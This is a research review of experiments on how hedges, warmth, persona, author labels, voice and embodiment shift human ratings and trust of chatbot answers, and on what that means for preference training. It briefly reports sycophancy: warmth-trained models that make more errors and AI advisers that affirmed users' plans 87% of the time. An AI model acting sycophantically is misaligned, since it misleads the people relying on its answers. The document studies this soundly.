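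In later versions of the game, players saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right decision. They did so 97% of the time when correct answers were always worded confidently and incorrect ones doubtfully. Other players saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20. Their accuracy was 76% over those 20 rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though the wording was reliable from then on. Five correct answers with doubtful wording had no such lasting effect, as accuracy rose from 66% to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

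### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues also searched for expressions of certainty and doubt in four datasets of human preferences used to train a public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose answers expressing doubt 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers expressing certainty.

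Words of certainty, such as "definitely", gave answers no advantage. They were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain answers to answers that used them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than toward certainty. A plain answer may already sound confident, so adding words of certainty would make little difference. Similarly, cautious answers in Hosking's experiment had the lowest quality scores, while assertive wording raised scores only slightly.

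However, these data are observational. A model may hedge more on subjects it handles poorly, and raters may have rejected those answers for their content. The differences are also small, and not every dataset has the same pattern. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares the preferences of people with those of AI models that act as judges. One of its features describes answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". People were less likely to choose such answers, while all three AI judges were more likely to. The feature mixes several qualities, and embracing uncertainty in life is different from doubting a fact, so the result is only weak evidence about hedges. It is still a reason not to assume that people dislike every form of uncertainty.

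### When confidence is informative

Raters who can't check the facts have good reason to favor confident answers if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 answered 53% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they used words of certainty and 32% when they used words of doubt, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive an explanation was and how certain the model was internally.

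More recent work also finds that models lose information when they put their certainty into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option predicted its accuracy best, followed by the hedges it wrote and then the percentages it stated. Among human readers, Italian and Hindi speakers read expressions of low certainty as more confident than speakers of most of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less confident. Raters from different countries might therefore penalize the same hedge to different degrees.

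People benefit when wording matches accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the stated confidence fit the model's internal confidence. In those trials, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own final multiple-choice answers did not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this directly by putting hedges on exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, they had no significant effect, and 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct.

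Even if raters use confidence sensibly, their votes can exaggerate its value. A rater who can't judge the content at all, and knows only that confident answers are right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, would pick the most correct answers by always choosing the confident one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such votes would give confidence an enormous β, although the wording is only a modest clue to correctness. Real raters know something about the content, which weakens the effect, but a forced choice still records only which answer seems better, not how slight the evidence was. Training could then reward confident wording far more than its link to correctness justifies.

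### Telling sensible inference from bias

To find out whether raters are drawing a reasonable conclusion or showing a bias, an experiment has to control several things that usually vary together:

- **The claims, length and format of the answers.** Only the expressions of certainty should differ. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives one way to produce such material: its prompt asks a model to write the same answer in many sentences at several levels of confidence.
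- **The link between wording and correctness.** Kim and colleagues removed it by placing hedges at random. Any preference for the unhedged answers then has no basis in accuracy within the experiment.
- **What raters believe about that link.** People bring expectations from ordinary conversation, where confident speakers may well be right more often. Random hedges alone don't show that raters are biased, because nobody has told them that the hedges are random.
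- **What raters know about the subject.** In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people interpreted 14 expressions of uncertainty in statements that nobody could verify, so that their own knowledge would not affect how they read the expressions.

Practice rounds with feedback could teach one group of raters that confident answers are right more often, and another that wording is unrelated to correctness. Both groups would then choose between the same matched pairs. In the second group, a preference for confident answers should disappear if raters were treating confidence as evidence of correctness, but would persist if it were a bias. Zhou's game used feedback in this way, but it measured whether people relied on an answer, not which of two answers they preferred.

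In a simpler test, researchers would tell raters that both answers in a pair are correct. Confident wording then gives no further information about accuracy, so raters who still favor the confident version are responding to its style. The test would not suit questions on which the evidence is uncertain, because there the hedge is part of the content.

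## Experiments on persona, name and tone

A chatbot's persona is the character it appears to have, including its name, gender, tone, stated role and use of "I". Some researchers vary the persona by rewriting answers in another tone, which can also change the content. Others keep the text the same and change what they tell people about its author.

### A friendly chatbot with false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, received false information, and rated how credible it was. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people got a highly conversational assistant and others a less conversational one, and the first group trusted their assistant more.

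Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. People seem to apply this belief less when a machine chats with them.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes four versions: a small warning icon, a button that people had to click to continue, a button they could ignore, and no check at all. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When the button was optional, nearly half clicked it. Those people may have been more skeptical to begin with, so their lower trust can't be attributed entirely to the button. The required button is a fairer test because everyone who saw it had to click it.

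The higher trust is purely a presentation effect only if both assistants made the same false claims in equal detail, which is hard to ensure with conversational replies. Sundar says chatbots' answers seem tailored because they respond so specifically to the user's question, and a reply that addresses the question more closely differs in content as well as tone.

### The same answer in a warmer tone

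In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled the content more tightly. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers generated neutral answers and then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite them with emojis and emotional words. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system.

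When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (p = 0.030). When it was right, the estimated effect was almost as large but not quite significant (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasize the wrong answers, but the two estimates are too close to suggest that the effect of warmth depends on whether the chatbot is right. Across all answers, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077), so this is modest evidence that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot.

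Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people answered correctly. This is compatible with warmth increasing agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers, because each question had four options and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none. The contrast in tone was fairly small. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm chatbot's at 5.66, so a colder baseline might have produced a larger effect.

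### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared four chatbot traits. They had 115 people, most of them young adults, chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. Hidden instructions told the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of two traits. These were warmth and competence for 58 people, and cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57.

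The table shows how much ratings rose on a 7-point scale between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Trait | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 3.02 | Not significant | 0.41 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | Not significant | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Competence had by far the largest effects on trust and usefulness. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human, closer and more similar to the user, but no more trustworthy or useful. Claiming to share a user's sadness might therefore raise a chatbot's scores when raters judge connection but not when they judge usefulness.

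The model wrote each reply during the conversation, so the wording varied freely. A model told to be minimally competent presumably gives worse answers, so the effect of competence may mainly reflect people correctly noticing bad answers. The warmth results are harder to interpret. Warmth raised ratings of competence by 0.40, which is consistent with a halo effect, but the warmer replies may also have been more helpful.

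Most of the gains came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. Raising it further, to maximal, had no significant effect on trust or human-likeness. If today's chatbots are already at least moderately warm, making them warmer may add little to their ratings.

### When warmth changes the content

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that models trained to be warmer made more errors. If raters compared such a model with the original, their votes would reflect both its tone and its mistakes. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by settling the answer's content before adding warmth.

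Researchers can check whether only the tone differs by comparing the claims in the warm and neutral versions. If the warm version leaves out a warning, softens a criticism or accepts a user's false belief, its content has changed too. When someone has asked for emotional support, comforting words may be part of the content.

Raters may reward warm responses without noticing that the content is worse. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. If raters respond to warmth in the same way, training for more warmth could also increase errors.

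### Evidence against a simple preference for humanlike text

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that people tended to slightly prefer text that sounds less human. Their measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code a negative one. High-scoring text tends to use "I" and other pronouns, and it also scores high on a related measure of social closeness (a correlation of 0.87).

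Cheng and colleagues found that chosen answers were less humanlike than rejected ones in all five preference datasets they examined. The largest gap was about 4%, in PRISM, which records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. For greetings, chosen answers were 3% more humanlike, but this difference was not significant. The results did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

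These are observational data, and the answers differ in more than tone. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how old it is. In the rejected answer, the chatbot claims to be 30 years old, while in the chosen one it explains that it is an AI. The humanlike answer is false, so rejecting it doesn't show a dislike of humanlike tone. AI models rather than people scored UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets. A cleaner test would change a single feature, as Cohn and colleagues (2024) did when they compared "I" with "the system".

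Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which the chosen answer was the less humanlike one. On 500 prompts where its answers were clearly less humanlike than the original model's, annotators preferred the new model on 40% and the original on 36%, but the difference was not significant. Some annotators praised the original as friendly and personable, while others found the new model's answers more to the point or disliked an AI system apologizing when it can't feel sorry. Training on 500 randomly chosen pairs also made the model less humanlike, which suggests that ordinary preference data already steer models somewhat away from a humanlike tone.

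People may trust a conversational chatbot more yet still reject humanlike answers in comparisons. Liao and Sundar's participants judged the credibility of one answer, without seeing a shorter one beside it. In a pairwise comparison, the other answer can use the space taken up by "Happy to help!" for information. Culture may also matter. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which covers experiments in several countries, reports that humanlike design made chatbots seem more human in all of them, but its effects on trust and engagement varied.

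### Perceived gender

In *Gender and Task Alignment*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to rate the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of AI assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. But they rated assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The task made no difference to their ratings of assistants they perceived as masculine.

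An average over all tasks could hide this bias completely. If a feminine persona raises an assistant's score by 0.3 on half the tasks and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though every score is biased. As with displayed work, a single β cannot describe such a cue.

The result depends on how feminine participants found each assistant, and people who perceive a strong gender in a chatbot may also hold stronger stereotypes. To show a presentation effect, researchers would also need to have female and male assistants use the same words for the same task.

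### The same text with a different author

Experiments that change only a reply's label separate delivery from content more cleanly. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI system, though an AI system wrote every reply. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Among those given the human label, participants who suspected that AI had helped gave lower ratings.

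Each participant got a reply to their own story, so the wording differed between the two groups. But the model wrote the replies in the same way for both, and the labels were random, so differences in content should average out. In the first study, participants rated replies labeled as human about a third of a standard deviation higher (d = 0.34). A random rating from the human-labeled group would be higher than one from the other group about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project with a newer model and 272 people, found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47).

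*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both who wrote a message and who it was labeled as coming from. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but people felt less heard when they believed that a message came from AI. Wakslak says in a USC news release (2024) that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. An experiment that only compared correctly labeled AI and human messages would therefore have found almost no difference, even though both the content and the label affected how heard people felt.

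The two effects do not always balance. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI replies kept their advantage even when people knew who had written them.

Labels affect judgments of facts too:

- **Medical advice.** *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found advice more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) under a human label than under an AI label. "Human + AI" did no better than "AI". The label had no effect on how comprehensible people found the advice, so it did not simply lower every score.
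- **News headlines.** Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in two experiments with 4,976 people that an AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it.
- **Arguments.** In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people who judged comments for logical fallacies gave higher trust ratings to comments labeled as human-written than to those labeled as AI-written. The participants reported high levels of AI expertise, which evidently did not protect them.

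An experiment may find no effect because participants overlooked the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of participants who read a text with an AI label later said that the text had no source.

### Labels in pairwise choices

Most of these studies used pointwise ratings, but Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used pairwise comparisons. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one short story in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version in each of the same styles. They then asked 556 people which passage of each pair matched the style better:

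| Labels | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

We can estimate β for the human label from these figures with the Bradley–Terry formula. With swapped labels, the AI passage has the human label, so Δquality + β is 0.47, the value that corresponds to a 61.5% win rate. With correct labels, the human-written passage has it, so Δquality − β is −0.09. Solving the two equations gives a β of about 0.28 and a Δquality, the AI passages' lead in quality, of about 0.19. Between equally good passages, the one labeled human would win 57% of the time. The formula also predicts that the AI passages should win 55% of the time without labels, which is almost exactly what happened.

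One label named Queneau and his translator, while the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some people may have been responding to a famous writer's name rather than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin tested more neutral labels only on AI models acting as judges, and the judges still favored text labeled as human. With the original labels, the AI judges' choices shifted by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people.

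### Model names and national origin

A well-known model's name might similarly influence votes. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged one another's texts under correct, swapped and missing names. Swapping the names changed their preferences considerably. In one set of swapped names, the highest score was 60.7%, when Gemini judged ChatGPT's text under Claude's name.

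Haverals and Martin's results show that AI judges are a poor guide to the size of the effect in people. The closest human evidence concerns a model's country of origin. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants discussed a controversial topic with GPT-4o after reading that it was a new model from either the United States or China. It was equally persuasive in both cases. But the study measured persuasion rather than preference, and the invented model had no reputation. To measure the effect of a brand, researchers could show voters the same pairs of answers with correct, swapped and missing model names, as Haverals and Martin did with authors' names.

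### Higher ratings without a change in behavior

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser which kind they had. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

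People rated the AI advisers as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (0.92) and convincing (0.91). But average donations did not differ significantly between AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40).

The AI and human advisers gave very different advice, so the higher ratings are not an effect of the AI label. The AI advisers wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and gave more facts and reasons. They were also more sycophantic, with 87% affirming what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the humans. The higher ratings are consistent with the research on labels, because a large advantage in content can outweigh a penalty for being labeled AI.

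The donations are a weak test of whether highly rated advice has more influence. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so following the AI more closely would have led people to donate about the same amount.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, some saw a banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and some saw no banner. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

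Cues that change only ratings still matter for training. The result can even reverse depending on whether raters score the replies or choose who responds. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people gave AI replies better scores but chose a human when they could decide who would respond.

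## Experiments on hearing an answer instead of reading it

Text-to-speech software can read an answer aloud word for word, so researchers can compare how people judge it when they hear it and when they read it. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, note that many developers of speech models take preference data collected for text and convert the answers to audio. This assumes that raters would have made the same choices if they had heard the answers.

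### The same answers on screen and aloud

To test that assumption, Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from the PRISM preference dataset, along with two chatbot answers to each. They deliberately included 25 pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. A program called Kokoro read all 200 answers in one neutral female voice, and the researchers checked every clip for mispronunciations.

The analysis covered ratings from 94 people, of whom 48 read the answers and 46 listened to them. Each person judged 20 pairs, which gave about nine ratings per answer in each modality. Everyone read the earlier conversation as text, then read or heard the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once and could then replay it, and readers could reread. In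 23% of audio trials, listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from differences between raters and chance. For a single rating, it was only 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text. Averaging about nine ratings raised it to 0.81 in audio and 0.74 in text. The differences between audio and text were not significant, so there was no sign that listening made the scores noisier.

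Listeners scored the same answers about 6 points higher than readers did. They also scored content higher when they thought the sound quality was better. This fits the halo effect, though people who liked an answer may also have rated its sound quality higher.

Longer answers got higher scores from both listeners and readers. The same increase in length raised scores by 3.5 points among listeners and 4.9 among readers, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length mattered less to listeners because they can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is.

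Raters also favored whichever answer came second, by about 2.6 points. This recency effect did not differ detectably between text and audio, so it seems to come from receiving answers one at a time. Annotators who see two texts side by side may avoid it, but long audio clips have to be played one after the other. The researchers varied which answer came first, which balances the effect across a panel but doesn't remove it from individual votes.

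When listeners preferred one answer, their scores for the two answers were also closer together than readers' scores were, with an average gap of 28 points compared with 42. A developer who used a cut-off for ties based on text ratings would therefore discard many real preferences among listeners.

### What 53% agreement means

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether the readers' average scores and the listeners' average scores favored the same answer. They did on 53 of the 100 prompts, about the rate expected by chance. Two separate groups of readers would also disagree on many prompts, because raters differ, so this result alone doesn't show that people want different answers when they listen.

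We can estimate how often two independent text panels would agree. Take the gap between the average scores of the two answers to each prompt. If these gaps are normally distributed around zero in both panels, with a correlation of r between the panels, then

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The reported reliability of 0.74 is for the average text score of a single answer. The gap between two answers' scores can be much less reliable, because part of the 0.74 may come from prompts where both answers are good or both are bad, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. If the gaps also had a reliability of 0.74, agreement would be 76%, and the 53% would be strong evidence that modality changes the winner. It may therefore be weaker evidence if the gaps are less reliable.

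Broukhim and colleagues checked this more directly on 30 of the prompts by repeatedly splitting each panel into two random halves and comparing the winners. The halves agreed only 54% of the time in text and 56% in audio. Full panels should agree more often because they average over more people. The formula above, with the standard correction for doubling the number of raters, predicts that two full text panels would agree about 58% of the time.

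This estimate is rough, and text raters were less consistent on those 30 prompts than on the full set, so the true benchmark probably lies between 58% and 76%. With 100 prompts, the observed 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is compatible with a benchmark of 58%, and therefore with modality making no difference.

A second analysis gives better evidence that hearing an answer instead of reading it affects ratings. For each rater and prompt, the researchers subtracted one answer's score from the other's. They compared two statistical models of this gap, one in which listening shifted it equally on every prompt and one in which the shift could vary by prompt. The second model fitted significantly better (p < 0.001), and the shifts had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If the shifts are normally distributed, listening moved the gap by more than 13 points in either direction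 on about a third of prompts.

This test is stronger because it uses the size of every preference, whereas the 53% figure reduces all the ratings of a prompt to a single match or mismatch. It also accounts for how much people disagree within each modality. But it doesn't show how many winners changed, since a preference can weaken without reversing.

When both answers are read in the same voice, the effect of the voice should cancel out under the Bradley–Terry formula. Preferences still changed here, apparently because speech suits some content better than others. Subtracting a fixed bonus for speech would not correct the data.

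The prompts with the largest shifts suggest some reasons. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one (82 against 48), while listeners preferred the single fact (91 against 58). One listener complained that the longer answer went off course. In another pair, a film recommendation ended with made-up dialogue. Readers largely ignored the extra text, but listeners, who had to hear it all, scored that answer 34 and the other 75. When a third prompt asked for a six-month wrestling storyline, listeners favored a lively story that broke off partway through, but readers marked it down.

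The researchers chose these examples because the disagreement was extreme, so chance probably exaggerates the differences. The same caution applies to a pattern they noticed afterwards, that the winner changed on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained ones. Listeners' written comments mentioned "user" and "help" more often, while readers' comments mentioned "detail" more often. This may mean that listeners pay more attention to whether an answer serves the person asking, but word counts are weak evidence for that.

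### Other voices and spoken conversations

One neutral voice can't represent all speech, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated the audio experiment on 30 prompts with three other voices and 48 new raters. The table compares the new raters with the original groups on the same prompts. The last column shows how much scores rose, in points, for the same increase in length.

| Delivery | Average gap when choosing a winner | Effect of length |
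|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.4 | 5.32 |
| Original female voice | 29.3 | 4.73 |
| Male voice from the same program | 28.1 | 1.83 |
| Higher-pitched female voice | 26.1 | 2.99 |
| Expressive voice | 36.7 | 6.68 |

The gaps were also smaller with the male voice and the higher-pitched female voice. With the expressive voice, whose pitch varied almost twice as much as the original's, the gap was closer to that for text. Length sensitivity differed significantly between voices, and the estimate for the expressive voice was higher than for text, so speech does not always weaken the effect of length. The expressive voice also came from a different program and spoke faster, at 200 words a minute instead of 158, which may have made long answers less tedious. The experiment did not isolate loudness or emotional delivery, which could affect AI judges of speech as well as people.

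In the main experiment, people read the conversation leading up to the answers, though in a spoken conversation they would hear it. Two more groups heard it. When one voice read both the user's and the chatbot's turns, the average gap was 16.5 points, similar to the 19.0 among the original listeners on these prompts. The gap rose to 29.1 when the user and the chatbot had different voices, close to the readers' 31.9. Length had almost no effect in either group.

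Ten of the 22 raters who heard one voice gave nearly the same score to everything, which would make the gaps small whatever they thought of the answers. The slower half of the group did distinguish between answers, and their average gap was 19.6, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. But the groups are small, and the researchers can't tell whether the single voice made people lose interest or whether they happened to recruit less attentive raters.

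### Belief in spoken answers

Other experiments tested whether people believe spoken information more than written information, rather than which of two answers they prefer. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) showed German participants short search results or played them recordings of a smart speaker reading the same text. Some results contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. The first experiment had 399 participants, and a preregistered replication had 398.

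Listeners rated the information slightly more credible than readers did in both experiments (5.66 against 5.44 on a 7-point scale in the first, 5.75 against 5.54 in the repeat). They were also less sensitive to errors. False information lowered credibility by 0.36 points among listeners and 0.57 among readers in the first experiment, and by 0.31 and 0.50 in the repeat.

Gaiser and Utz also varied whether the answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered credibility in text but not in speech. The repeat experiment did not confirm this difference between text and speech. In both experiments, though, listeners found answers without a source about as credible as answers that named a reputable one. This matters because smart speakers often give no source.

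Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, added a chatbot to the comparison in two experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Some watched a video of a voice assistant answering questions, some watched a chatbot type the same answers, and some read them as encyclopedia entries. Half the answers contained errors, including contradictions that people could detect without knowing the subject, such as a recommendation to make loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

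In both experiments, people believed the voice assistant more than the encyclopedia and were worse at distinguishing its accurate answers from its faulty ones. They did better with the chatbot than with the voice assistant in the first experiment, but not in the second. They did significantly worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia only in the second experiment. Half the participants in that experiment used unbranded versions instead of Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia, and the branding made no detectable difference.

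In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz gives an example of a contradiction that people recognised less often in speech. An answer listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis, then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. However, people in the experiments rated credibility and were not asked to point out errors, so listeners may have missed the contradictions, or noticed something odd and given the speaker the benefit of the doubt.

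The largest of these studies, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers on screen, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them. Each answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. But the voice had no overall effect on how risky they thought it would be to rely on the information, whether they would check it elsewhere, or how trustworthy they found the system. Using "I" instead of "the system" had no overall effect on any rating. But with "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may sound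 like an expert when the subject is medications and like mere opinion when it is careers, but they describe the expert explanation as speculative.

### Social presence or the difficulty of rereading

Utz suggests two reasons why people find speech more credible than text. A humanlike voice may create social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, and people usually assume that others are telling the truth in conversation. Speech is also harder to check for contradictions because listeners can't reread it.

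Cohn's experiment favors the social explanation, since people could reread every answer and still found the spoken ones more accurate. It isn't conclusive, because hearing the text may also have kept their attention on it for longer. But a conversational format can evidently make errors more believable even without a voice, which also supports the social explanation. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* had people read the same health texts as a chatbot conversation, an online article or a forum discussion. The chatbot format was no more credible than the article overall, but people believed false texts more when they read them as a chatbot conversation.

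Anderl and colleagues found signs of both causes. Participants reported more social presence with the voice assistant and the chatbot than with the encyclopedia, and the two conversational systems did not differ significantly. They also found speech harder to understand than either kind of text, so processing fluency alone would predict lower credibility for speech. The experiments suggest that difficulty can make a message less convincing but also make its errors harder to catch. The researchers did not vary social presence or difficulty separately, so their analysis can't establish that either caused the higher credibility.

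Some findings contradict the social explanation. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an experiment with 450 people, participants found a text assistant more humanlike than a voice assistant. The voice assistant also took more mental effort to use, which could make people more aware that it was trying to persuade them. Conversation can also make omissions more noticeable. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant were more likely to mention that a grade was missing from a conversation than from a Yelp listing.

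Researchers could separate the two causes by showing text that disappears after one reading, so that it is as hard to revisit as speech but has no voice. Anderl and colleagues suggest the reverse test, in which people still have to listen but the voice sounds more mechanical, to reduce social presence.

### Live calls and everyday use

If voices influence people mainly through social cues, changing a voice's apparent gender might change its influence. Busby and colleagues (PNAS, 2026) tested this in live phone calls between AI callers and about 4,300 US adults. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Participants first gave their views on government spending on national defense and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of these topics and a caller that sounded like a man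 or a woman.

The gender of the caller's voice made no meaningful difference to how much the caller changed people's views. This is a good test because people held real conversations and the callers followed the same instructions whatever their voice. In ordinary conversation, men and women may also differ in what they say, which makes the effect of the voice hard to isolate.

An average can still hide opposite effects, as Videira and DeAndrea found for the perceived gender of AI assistants. The research group's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports that female-sounding callers were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding callers were not. This finding concerns particular combinations of voice and position, so it needs replication more than the main result, which compares all male and female voices.

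Voices can also affect how listeners see a speaker without persuading them. In *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender and Self-Disclosure*, Chinese women who had given birth rated a female AI voice as warmer and more competent than a male one for postpartum follow-up calls. The setting and the all-female sample may explain much of that preference. Similarity between the voice and the listener's own may matter more than gender. Nautilus reports on marketing research in which people found voices similar to their own more persuasive.

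The phone study can't show whether speech is more persuasive than text, because every participant heard a voice. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, examined that difference in everyday use by surveying active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. Whether people saw the AI as a social actor or a tool was related to how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. Whether they mainly typed or talked to it had no such indirect effect on credibility. The analysis of changes within the same person over time did not support enjoyment or perceived intelligence as explanations.

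A survey can't control what the AI told people, and users chose whether to type or talk. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that talking to an AI system makes people trust it more through social presence. The result is easier to reconcile with the experiments if trust in a system and belief in a particular answer are separate judgments. Cohn's participants found spoken answers more accurate but the system no more trustworthy. Anderl's participants said they trusted online encyclopedias most, yet they found the same information more credible when a voice assistant delivered it. Preference data record judgments of particular answers, so a survey of general trust could miss the effect that reaches a reward model.

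## Experiments on faces, avatars and robot bodies

Embodiment means giving an AI system a visible face or body, on a screen or as a robot. For example, xAI added animated 3D characters to its Grok chatbot app in July 2025 (Hamada and Gu, 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*). If a voice can make the same answer more credible, a face might too. Robotics researchers have compared systems with and without bodies for over twenty years, but they have mostly studied how people get along with a machine rather than how good its answers seem.

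### Robots in the room and on a screen

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviews 33 experiments that compared robots in the same room as the user with robots on video and with virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive, people saw them more positively, and people performed better when using them. When a robot and a virtual character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in much the same way. Li concludes that the difference comes from physical presence rather than from having a physical body.

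Most AI avatars appear on screens, so this suggests that they gain little from imitating a robot. But both systems in Li's on-screen comparison had visible bodies, so the comparison doesn't show whether a face is better than no face.

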